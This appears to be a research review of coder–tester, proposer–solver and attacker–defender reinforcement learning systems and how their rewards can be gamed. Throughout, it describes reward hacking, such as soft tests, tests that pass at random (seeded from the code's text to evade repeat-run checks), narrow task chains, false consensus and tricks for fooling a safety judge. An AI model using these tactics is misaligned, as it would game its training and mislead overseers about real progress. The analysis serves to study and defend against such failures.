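A shared reward encourages soft tests only if soft tests raise it. In the coder–tester loop in *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu et al., 2025), both agents receive a team reward, the program's pass rate on trusted tests that neither of them wrote. The tester can therefore raise the reward by writing tests that help the coder repair the program, but not by writing soft ones.

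The tester in *Stronger-MAS* also gets an individual reward when a correct reference program passes its tests. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which 80% of the tester's individual score comes from agreement with the reference and 20% from writing well-formed tests. It explains that the reference keeps the tester from earning reward for the coder's work. Neither individual reward depends on finding a fault, so a tester could game either one by writing trivial tests, without any collusion.

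Self-collusion requires rewarding the tester more when the program passes the tester's own tests. Even without that reward, a habit learned in one role might carry over to the other, because the two roles share weights and every update to the coder also changes the tester. Skills do seem to carry over. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles, and it solved 35.94% of coding problems on the first attempt, against 33.51% for a version trained only to code. Their experiments do not test whether a preference for passing tests also carries over.

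### What Code-A1 measured

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open coding models, on 9,688 hard problems. For each problem, the coder wrote eight programs, and the tester wrote eight suites of five tests for each program. The comparison models learned from human-written tests or from self-play, in which one model wrote both the programs and the tests. The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks.

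| Parameters | Before training | Human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but by only 0.3 to 1.5 points over self-play and 0.4 to 1.0 over human-written tests. These scores come without any measure of variation between training runs. As a rough comparison, two training runs of Nunez and Najafirad's own 7-billion-parameter system differed by 0.61 points. Code-A1's lead over self-play at that size is about half as large.

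More importantly, these scores do not measure self-collusion. To prevent it, Wang and colleagues hid the programs from the self-play model when it wrote tests. In one ablation, a run with one component removed, they also hid the programs from Code-A1's separate tester. Together with the main results, this ablation covers three of the four combinations of self-play or separate tester and visible or hidden programs at 1.5 billion parameters.

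| | Tester sees only the problem | Tester also sees the program |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | 55.88 | No run |
| Two separate models | 55.00 | 56.95 |

When neither tester saw the program, two models did slightly worse than one. At this size, then, Code-A1's advantage came from access to the program, and separation alone didn't help. Separation may still make that access safe, but only the missing run could show this, and it isn't in the appendices either. The Code-A1 paper supports its claim with an argument about rewards that offset each other and a citation to *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), which is about models that tamper with their own rewards, not about a coder and a tester. But the Code-A1 paper's description of self-play doesn't mention adding the two rewards together. If each role kept its own reward, the missing run might show no self-collusion.

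The self-play tester was not noticeably lenient. At all three model sizes, its valid tests caught a larger share of deliberately altered programs than Code-A1's did (55.57% against 53.14% at 7 billion parameters). But Code-A1's tests were more often correct, and multiplying the two measures gives it a narrow lead, 19.74 to 19.52 at 7 billion parameters.

The experiments with α did produce soft tests, but the coder and tester were separate models. At α = 1 the tester's reward depends only on validity, and Wang and colleagues report that it settled on trivial tests, which inflated the coder's reward. Both models benefited, but this was not collusion, because the tester would have earned the same if the program had failed. At α = 0, where soft tests bring no joint gain, training became unstable and the combined measure of test quality fell from 7.14 to 3.94. The tester no longer had any incentive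 to predict correct answers. Rescaling the coder's reward would remove the joint gain while keeping the reward for validity.

Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier programs failed on each problem. Once the store has entries for a problem, old and new tests count equally towards the coder's reward, and the tester's reward for difficulty depends on whether its new tests are harder than the old ones. This halves the joint gain from lenient tests. With the pass rate on old tests held fixed, raising P from 0.4 to 1 adds 0.15 to the sum instead of 0.3. A lenient tester can stop adding to the store, but an old test stays until programs have passed it often enough. Without the store, the average coding score at 1.5 billion parameters fell from 56.95 to 55.78, while test quality barely changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the store mainly stops the coder from reintroducing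 old bugs.

### Soft tests in other single-model systems

CURE trains one model as both coder and tester, but the coder's reward depends only on trusted tests supplied with each problem, so lenient tests from the tester don't increase it. The tester is given only the problem and is rewarded for writing tests that distinguish good programs from bad ones.

Suppose the model has written 16 programs, of which 6 are correct and 10 are wrong. If all 6 correct programs and 3 of the wrong ones pass a test, that test earns 10 − 3 = 7. A test that every program passes earns 0. A test that rejects a correct program but accepts 4 wrong ones earns −4. A simpler rule would give 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass, so the first two tests would earn the same.

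In the CURE paper's trial of that simpler rule on a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full rule. They passed incorrect tests 14.7% of the time, compared with 9.1%. The simpler rule made the tests more permissive, but they still caught most wrong programs.

Nunez and Najafirad call this drift "permissiveness collapse". Their tester is rewarded for how well a test's results separate better programs from worse ones, so a test that everything passes earns nothing. When the simple rule replaced this reward, the share of problems solved fell from 35.94% to 33.91%. The version with no tester role solved 33.51%, so the simple rule removed most of the benefit of learning to test. The coder did not fall below that level, probably because its reward still came from trusted tests. As in CURE, only the tester could gain from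 soft tests, so this is also a case of a generator gaming its reward.

Neither system fills the empty cell in the table. Wang and colleagues compare Code-A1 with CURE's models, and their 3-billion-parameter coder scored 66.15 against 64.33 for CURE's 7-billion-parameter one. But Code-A1 started from models specialised for programming and CURE from general ones, so the result is weak evidence about self-collusion. UTRL, another adversarial system, also uses two separate models, according to the summary in *RM-RF* (2026).

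### Seeing the code can weaken tests without any reward

Even if someone ran the missing experiment and found weak tests, self-collusion would not be the only explanation. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied five language models without training them, so no reward was at stake. The models wrote programs for standard benchmark problems, and the researchers kept the faulty ones whose faults were fairly hard to expose. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote independently of the code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

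This probably happens because the model treats the program as a guide to the right answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) cites earlier work in which tests written from buggy code often asserted the buggy behaviour. Given the faulty median function, a model that does this would write a test expecting 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4.

This seems to conflict with Code-A1, where access to the program helped, but Code-A1 labels the program "Buggy Code", instructs the tester to find inputs that break it, and rewards the tester for succeeding. If a test predicts the wrong output, the system also replaces that output with the one from the known correct solution and keeps the test. A tester that copied the answer 3 from the faulty program would still produce a useful test, because the system would change the answer to 2.5.

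Hiding the program from a model while it writes tests keeps it from copying the program's mistakes, but it can still bring the same misunderstanding to both tasks. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) describes a system for industrial control programs in which one model writes the tests first and the code later, in separate sessions, and notes that a misreading of the specification can still appear in both. *ReqEvolve* (2026) calls the risk of having one model do both jobs "test-code collusion", though "shared blind spot" is a better name unless a reward encourages the tests and code to match.

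### What the known correct solution adds

Because Code-A1 checks every test against a known correct solution, its tester can go soft only by choosing easy inputs.

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote tasks and programs to solve them, and learned from its answers that matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's own programs, it contained the misreading in every task the researchers checked. After three rounds of training, the model correctly answered at most 3% of the questions that depended on the phrase. When the key came from programs written by a copy without the misreading, the model correctly answered between 23% and 58% of them in four runs. The copy was an ideal teacher because the researchers knew it did not have the misreading.

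Wang and colleagues list the need for a correct solution as a limitation and suggest that agreement among several programs might replace it. That would be risky if most of the programs shared a misreading, because they would agree on the wrong answer. Nunez and Najafirad give a similar warning about working without trusted tests. A version of their system that estimated correctness from its own programs and tests would have to deal with errors shared by the coding and testing roles.

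A correct solution also doesn't help with inputs that the tester never tries. In the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues, the better key taught the model to count numbers equal to the limit. But when the limit was missing from the list, the model increasingly counted the next number above it instead. Only 4 of the 10,924 tasks that the misreading models had written were of this kind. When the researchers explicitly asked for such tasks, none of the misreading model's 2,061 checkable tasks qualified, compared with 27% for a model without the misreading.

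## Can a model that sets training tasks earn reward without teaching anything?

In most of the systems described so far, people supply the problems and a model writes only the tests. In some newer systems, one model, the *proposer*, writes the problems too, and another, the *solver*, learns by attempting them. The proposer is the generator and the solver is the target, though the same set of weights is often used for both.

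A good training task makes the solver better at later tasks, whereas a good unit test only has to expose a fault in an existing program. Measuring that improvement directly would take a separate training run for each task, so developers usually reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. The proposer can therefore earn reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing useful, called *degenerate tasks*.

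### Why tasks of middling difficulty earn the most

A solver usually makes several attempts at each task, and GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the group's average. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, their rewards are identical and the solver learns nothing. A group of eight attempts has mixed results more than 99% of the time when the solver has a 50% chance of success on each, but only 8% of the time when that chance is 99%. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the variance of a task's rewards sets a lower bound on the expected improvement from training on it. For pass-or-fail rewards, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is highest when p is one half.

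Researchers first tried the idea on simulated agents. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar et al., 2017), one agent, Alice, did a task and a second agent, Bob, had to repeat or undo it. Alice earned more reward the longer Bob took compared with her, so her best tasks were quick for her and slow for Bob. She could hardly set an impossible task, since she had just done it herself.

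In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis and colleagues (2020) had a generator build mazes for a learner. A generator that earns reward only when the learner fails can build mazes with no way out. Their method, PAIRED, added a second learner and rewarded the generator for how much the second learner outscored the first. An impossible maze earns nothing because both learners fail. The generator and the second learner both gain when the first learner does badly, so PAIRED deliberately allies them to keep the mazes solvable.

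*Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* (both 2025) brought the idea to language models, using a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rewards in both. In Absolute Zero, the tasks involve code, and a computer runs the code to find the right answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver never succeeds. R-Zero's proposer earns 1 if the solver succeeds half the time and nothing if it always or never succeeds, with a deduction for repeated questions. But R-Zero has no outside answer key. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so a question with no right answer can earn the full reward if half of the solver's answers agree.

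### A model that plants bugs for itself

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied proposer–solver training to real software by having one 32-billion-parameter model plant bugs in code repositories and then repair them. As proposer, the model works out how to run the repository's tests, damages the code, and deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As solver, it gets the damaged repository and a description of the test changes to reverse, and must make the original tests pass.

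Before the solver sees a bug, the system checks that enough tests pass on the original code, that enough of those fail once the bug is in place, and that the weakened tests hide some of the failures. It also restores the damaged files one at a time. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file contributed nothing to the bug and the system rejects the proposal. After each repair the system puts the original test files back, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. A failed repair can become a new bug for another attempt.

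The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −α if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s in all other cases

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8, so the proposer earns 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts and −0.575 for one that it repairs seven times. The reward is higher when the solver succeeds less often, but only if it succeeds at least once, so a bug that is almost impossible to repair usually brings a penalty. If the true chance of repair is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time, and the proposer then gets −0.8.

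The best difficulty follows from the average reward. Let p be the true chance that one attempt succeeds. The expression 1 − (1 + α)s already equals −α when s is 1, so only the case of eight failures needs a correction. There the expression would give 1 and the actual reward is −α, which is lower by 1 + α. Eight failures have probability (1 − p)⁸, and s equals p on average. The expected reward for a valid bug is therefore

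1 − (1 + α)p − (1 + α)(1 − p)⁸ = 1 − (1 + α)[p + (1 − p)⁸].

It is highest where 8(1 − p)⁷ = 1, which gives p = 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 0.26. (Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 0.2, from a plotted curve.) Changing α doesn't move the peak, but adding attempts moves it to a lower p, because more attempts make a rare success easier to detect. With 16 attempts, the best p is about 0.17.

| Chance of repair | Proposer's expected reward | Solver's expected reward | Together |
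|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.68 | −0.98 | −1.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.48 | −0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Above 0.26, easier bugs help the solver and hurt the proposer. A pair that pooled these rewards would earn the most from trivial bugs (last column), as in Code-A1. But Wei and colleagues reward each role separately, so a trivial bug is among the proposer's worst choices.

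### Two ways to hold the solver at 26%

The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, not on whether the solver improves. Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently intelligent proposer could therefore keep the solver at the ideal success rate forever, and they describe two strategies for doing so.

A proposer can earn reward without teaching the solver anything by writing a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does. The proposer's average reward is then 0.37 and the solver's is −0.48. The solver has nothing to learn from the test because, on average, no repair does better than any other.

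A developer could require a test to give the same result every time it runs on the same code. Running each test twice would catch only some violations, since two runs of a test with a 26% pass rate give the same result 62% of the time. Ten runs would all give the same result only about 5% of the time. But no number of runs would expose a proposer that derives the "random" number from the text of the code, because each repair would then get the same result every time. That result would have nothing to do with the repair's quality, and the proposer can add an exception so that the original code always passes. If the proposer can't change the tests, it can put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

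The other strategy, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, is to vary the difficulty of a single kind of task. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can keep adding digits. It can also chain easier tasks and require the solver to complete them all. Six independent tasks, each with an 80% success rate, give a combined rate of 26%. When the solver reaches 90% on each task, a chain of 13 brings the combined rate back to about 25%, and at 95% a chain of 26 does the same. The solver learns something, but only about one narrow kind of problem.

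In both strategies, the generator (the proposer) games its reward in a way that leaves the target (the solver) worse off. This isn't collusion, because the solver doesn't benefit. With an ordinary bug of the same initial difficulty, the solver's reward would start at −0.48 and rise as it learned. With the random test it stays at −0.48, and with the chain it keeps falling back. The proposer gains because it no longer has to find new kinds of bug. The solver could help the proposer by failing on purpose whenever a bug became too easy, but each deliberate failure would lower its own reward by 2, with no benefit in return.

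### What proposers did in training

Wei and colleagues arrived at these strategies by reasoning and do not report seeing either one in training. Their solver improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It consistently scored higher than a comparison model trained on human-written issues and tests in the same repositories. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play training never did, so what the solver learned from the planted bugs carried over to a different kind of task.

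The proposer may have failed to exploit its reward partly because it learned little from it. When Wei and colleagues replaced the solve-rate reward with 1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, the solver did almost as well. They suggest that the proposer can't learn what made a bug hard from a single noisy number based on eight attempts.

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, found a similar result with small coding puzzles. They counted a puzzle as useful if the solver succeeded in one, two or three of eight attempts. Training the proposer on live solver results raised the share of useful puzzles from 10% to 14%. Training it on the predictions of a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates difficulty from a language model's internal activations, raised the share to 20%. A better signal would presumably also make exploitation easier to learn, so the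 good results with a noisy reward are weak evidence about longer training with a less noisy one. Wei and colleagues trained for only 150 steps.

The proposer did write poor tasks when the prompt simply asked for bugs. It tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which taught the solver less than the bugs it produced when told to remove whole blocks of code or undo past fixes. The one-line bugs were the simplest way to follow a vague instruction. They don't look like an attempt to earn more reward, since the reward penalises bugs that are too easy.

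In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, training the proposer on the probe's predictions raised the share of its coding puzzles about sorting or ordering from 32% to 74%. This is *mode collapse*, in which a generator narrows to a few kinds of output. The proposer still improved by the usual measures, as the share of valid puzzles rose from 67% to 91% and twice as many were of useful difficulty. The researchers didn't train a solver on the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how much the narrowing would have hurt a solver. The narrowing was not consistent in mathematics, where the share of the most common topic rose from 61% to 75% when the proposer wrote for a 3-billion-parameter solver but fell to 52% when it wrote for a 7-billion-parameter one.

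### What happens without a validity gate

A *validity gate* is a filter that admits a generated task only if it passes an outside check. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a gate matters more than the rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a short Python program, an input and a claimed output, and the solver had to predict what the program would print. The gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it finished and printed the same thing both times. With the gate off, any proposal in the right format went into the training pool.

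The researchers also varied the *grounding* of each reward, or whether it relied on something outside the model. A grounded solver earned reward for predicting the program's real output. An ungrounded solver earned reward for agreeing with itself. It gave 16 answers to each task, and each answer earned a reward equal to the fraction of the 16 that matched it. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against the program's real output if the proposer's reward was grounded and against the output the proposer claimed if it was not.

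Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language to test whether quirks of Python explained the results. The model had never seen this language, which has 15 operators and in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The table shows the accuracy in each of the seven configurations. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language.

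| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
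| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the solver learned with the gate on and collapsed with it off, under every reward. With the gate, even a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself reached an accuracy of 0.67. Without it, accuracy fell below 0.01 even when both rewards used the real output.

Pu and colleagues describe two routes to collapse. A solver that earns reward for agreement can reach a false consensus, in which all 16 samples give the same wrong answer. Every sample then earns the maximum reward, so nothing in the reward pushes the solver to change. In the ungated Python runs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy approached 1, the largest possible, within about 200 steps. Bad tasks earned high rewards and so kept their influence, because the solver reached agreement most easily on ambiguous tasks.

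A solver with a grounded reward fails for another reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, decimal formatting or side effects. When a program's output can vary between runs, matching one recorded output is weak evidence that the solver understood the program.

The artificial language rules out such programs. There, without a gate, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting level, while the solvers with agreement rewards still got worse. Each score comes from 150 questions, so its sampling error is about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much larger than that, but the gains from 0.53 to about 0.6 are weaker evidence. The paper's claim that no reward is enough without a gate is broader than these results support. A grounded reward was enough to avoid collapse when the language itself guaranteed clear answers, though it did not produce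 much learning.

### How much can leak through?

A real gate will sometimes admit a bad task. Pu and colleagues simulated this by admitting a fixed fraction (the leak rate) of the programs that failed the check, in runs where neither reward used the real output. With a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on separate test questions of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%.

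A broader average, which included other kinds of coding questions, hid this failure. At a leak rate of 40%, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting level of 0.313, and it fell below that level only at 70%. A developer who watched only the average could fail to notice that the solver had lost the skill it was practising. The gap between reward and accuracy gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires the true answers.

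Pu and colleagues also tried loosening the gate after 150 strict steps. With a 5% leak from then on, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. Yet the run with the same leak from the beginning ended at 0.668. Either a late change does more harm than a constant leak or separate runs vary a good deal, so the experiments need repeating before anyone relies on the exact thresholds.

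Under the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool late in training, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the old ones. A looser gate didn't help. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the fact that the proposer couldn't keep finding new tasks of suitable difficulty, and they suggest adding tasks from outside.

### Is a false consensus collusion?

The setup most likely to count as collusion has no gate, calculates the proposer's reward using the real output, and rewards the solver for agreement. The paper's formulas give the following rewards for three possible outcomes.

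| Solver's 16 answers | Proposer | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 1 |
| Half correct, half giving the same wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All giving the same wrong answer | 1 | 1 |

A false consensus looks like tacit coordination because it doubles both rewards compared with a useful task of medium difficulty, while making the task worthless to the principal.

But the definition also requires the joint benefit to explain the behaviour, and there is little evidence that it does. The solver earns the same for agreeing on a right answer as on a wrong one, so it has no reason to favour the outcome that helps the proposer. Collapse also doesn't require a joint gain. When both rewards used the real output, they added up to 1 on every task, yet accuracy on ungated Python still fell to 0.002.

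The speed of collapse could count as evidence for coordination. On Python, accuracy fell faster when the proposer's reward used the real output than when it used the claimed output, which Pu and colleagues call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". A proposer rewarded on its own claim gains nothing from a false consensus if it has made the same mistake as the solver, so the joint gain is more dependable when the reward uses the real output. Pu and colleagues explain the difference without any joint gain, arguing that a proposer with access to the real output writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to agree on an answer. On the artificial language, the final scores were in the opposite order, 0.38 with the real output and 0.18 with the claimed one, which supports neither explanation.

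The false consensus is therefore better described as the solver gaming its own reward in a way that happened to benefit the proposer. A further run could test this by giving the proposer a fixed reward for every program and changing nothing else. If the solver collapsed just as fast, the proposer's gain would not have contributed to the collapse.

### Filters that rely on the models' agreement

Many systems from 2026 check that a task is valid before rewarding the proposer for its difficulty. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a task that fails its validity check earns the proposer nothing and never reaches the solver. For programming tasks, running the code is a strong check because the result doesn't depend on either model's judgment. Such checks are harder to find outside programming, so some systems use the solver to check tasks instead.

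Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Skill Self-Play* that rewarding proposers, the models that set tasks, for middling difficulty can encourage them to write unsolvable tasks that only look hard. For tasks that require calling a software tool correctly, their system accepts a proposal only if the solver's most common answer matches the proposer's. This check removes many broken tasks, but it can't catch a misreading that both models share, which is a risk because they start from the same weights.

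The check also gives both models an incentive to match answers, even if the answers are wrong. The difficulty reward limits that incentive, because the proposer earns nothing if the solver always agrees with it.

Requiring agreement may also make the accepted tasks easier, because the check removes hard tasks on which most of the solver's answers are wrong. In a comparison system without the special guidance described below, the solver succeeded on about 70% of the accepted tasks. Collusion is a poor explanation for this high rate, because the proposer receives a reward of only 0.6 for a task with a 70% success rate, compared with 1 at 50%.

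*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tried a different kind of filter. Its game was zero-sum at first, with the solver earning a score for its answer and the proposer earning the negative of the average score. In some experiments this degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". With one scoring model, for instance, the solver began to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped.

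As a remedy, they had a fixed copy of the original model rate the quality of each exchange, and added that rating to both players' rewards. If V is the average score and Q the average rating, the proposer receives −V + Q and the solver V + Q, which adds up to 2Q. The rating has the same effect as the outside benefit b in the test-writing game. It gives both models a reason to produce clear questions and helpful answers, and an equal reason to fool the rater. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, and they report no collusion. But the measured benefit was small. Against the original model, the version with the rating won 40.6% of comparisons and the zero-sum version won 40.1%.

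### Keeping the tasks varied

A gate that checks one task at a time can't detect when the tasks become less varied, because a thousand sorting puzzles may all be valid. R-Zero and J-Zero therefore deduct reward for near-duplicates, which J-Zero finds by comparing the wording of tasks. Results from Wolf and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough. When they scored each puzzle with two probes and used the lower score, the overlap in wording returned almost to its level before training (0.714 versus 0.711), but 69% of the puzzles were still about sorting or ordering.

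Greater variety also meant fewer useful puzzles. For the 7-billion-parameter solver, using two probes reduced the share of the most common topic from 67% to 54%, but the share of useful puzzles fell from 12.6% to 9.8%. That was still well above the 5.3% before training.

Other systems control variety through the prompt. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes showing the proposer a sample of earlier problems to encourage different ones. In *Tool-R0* (2026), Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues draw the subject, conversation type and number of tools at random before each task, so the proposer can't keep choosing the same ones. Huang and colleagues keep a growing library of "skills", each with instructions, examples and checks for one kind of task. Half of the training tasks come from the library and half from free exploration. The trained model scored 66.7 on tool-use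 benchmarks, against 64.1 for self-play without the library and 60.2 before training. Taking every task from the library gave worse results on one of the two benchmarks, so fixed categories can also reduce variety.

These controls make tunnel vision harder because the proposer no longer chooses the subject. But the proposer can still use the same trick in every subject, such as making each task longer.

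Acikgoz and colleagues also found that their solver averaged 47.8% when the two roles had separate weights and 30.4% when they shared weights. They attribute the difference to conflicting updates, since one role has to explore and the other has to be precise. Wei and colleagues had good results with shared weights, so the effect probably depends on the task or the size of the model.

### Real documents, real code and real goals

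Wei and colleagues recommend that proposers work from large and varied collections of real material, such as code repositories or documents. A bug in a real program involves structures the model would not have invented, and these structures vary between repositories. Yu and colleagues tested a small amount of human-written material in mathematics and general reasoning. Their proposer sometimes saw up to five human-written examples before it wrote a question, and the solver also trained on the human-written examples. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model.

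| Source of tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero (tasks checked by running code) | 52.8 |
| R-Zero (no outside material) | 53.7 |
| SPICE (questions based on documents) | 55.4 |
| About 2,300 human examples added | 55.1 |
| About 11,600 human examples added | 56.7 |

The three methods with outside material scored highest. Yu and colleagues took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper, so small differences between those scores and the others mean little. Part of the benefit may come from training the solver on the human examples, which would help even if the proposer had learned nothing from them.

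Chu and colleagues instead retrained the judge between rounds. Their system was still improving after ten rounds, but with a fixed judge it levelled off after about three. In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked after two rounds and then declined. The judge started as an existing reward model trained on outside preference data, so the result doesn't show that a closed loop can work without outside data.

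Real material doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the reward, because a proposer that can edit a real repository can still hide a random failure in it. Wei and colleagues therefore also advise developers to keep the proposer close to its original instructions and to stop self-play before tunnel vision sets in. Stopping early gives up one of the advantages self-play has in games like chess and Go, where more of it keeps producing stronger players.

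*CompassPlay* (2026) takes a more direct approach by calculating how training on a task would change the solver's weights. The proposer earns more when this change points in the same direction as the change that a set of reference problems would produce. A test that passes at random should earn little, even at the ideal success rate, because the updates it produces have no consistent direction. The reward depends on the quality of the reference problems, though, and a proposer that could see them might earn it by copying them. In the coding experiments, *CompassPlay* uses outside problems with known solutions and keeps them out of the proposer's prompt.

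## Does automated red teaming reward attackers for finding real weaknesses?

In red teaming, the generator is an *attacker* that writes prompts meant to draw harmful output from the target, the *defender*. The attacker earns reward when the defender fails, so it has less reason to be lenient than a model that sets exercises. But it can still earn reward without exposing many real weaknesses, for instance by repeating one trick or fooling the judge.

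According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues introduced in 2022 the idea of training one language model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier as the judge. Several newer systems train the defender at the same time, so an attack stops earning reward once the defender has learned to resist it.

### How both sides earn reward

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, which trains one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request, called the seed. It should make a harmful seed harder to recognise as harmful, and make a benign seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender responds to the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model, WildGuard,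 then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal.

The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. A second, similar reward covers refusals, since the defender should refuse harmful prompts and no others. The attacker receives the negative of both rewards. The table weights harm at 1 and refusal at 0.5, as *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) does for a similar system.

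| Prompt, according to the judge | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Benign | Harmful answer | −0.5 | 0.5 |

### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that if this kind of game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Their proof uses a simpler reward, in which an unsafe response earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0 and any other safe response earns at least 0. It works by contradiction:

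1. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium, but the defender responds unsafely to some prompt X.
2. The attacker could send X every time, which would hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible reward.
3. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so its current strategy must already hold the defender to −1.
4. The defender could then refuse everything and earn 0. It would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

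The second step works only if the attacker has an incentive to expose X. An attacker that gains enough from the defender's success would withhold X, as in the test-writing game.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same response to the same prompt. Wen and colleagues point out that if the defender's responses vary, the theorem guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the attacker currently holds the defender's score to 0, and the defender would answer another prompt well (+1) 60% of the time and unsafely (−1) 40% of the time. The defender would average 0.2 on that prompt, so the attacker has no reason to send it, and the unsafe answers remain.

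Wen and colleagues prove a stronger result for a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best response to every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. Every response is then at least as good as a refusal, and therefore safe. But the proof doesn't use the condition that the attacker must also respond optimally to the defender. It assumes that the defender already responds well to every prompt, which is what training against an attacker is supposed to achieve.

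### Do the assumptions hold in training?

The proof assumes that a refusal earns at least 0. In the table, a refusal earns 1.5 or 0.5, so the assumption holds, but only because harm has the larger weight. If refusal had the larger weight, refusing a benign prompt would earn the defender a negative reward, and giving a harmful answer to a prompt that looked benign would earn it a positive one.

A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem. This would be a good strategy if every prompt were harmful, so Self-RedTeam takes half its seeds from benign requests.

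The theorem counts an answer as safe if the judge classifies it as safe. If WildGuard misclassifies a harmful answer as safe, the defender earns reward for it and the attacker earns nothing for finding it. To check that their results didn't depend on such errors, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter defender with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and still scored it with WildGuard. This defender did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the one trained with WildGuard. Exploiting WildGuard's errors therefore can't explain most of the improvement, although the two judges may share some errors.

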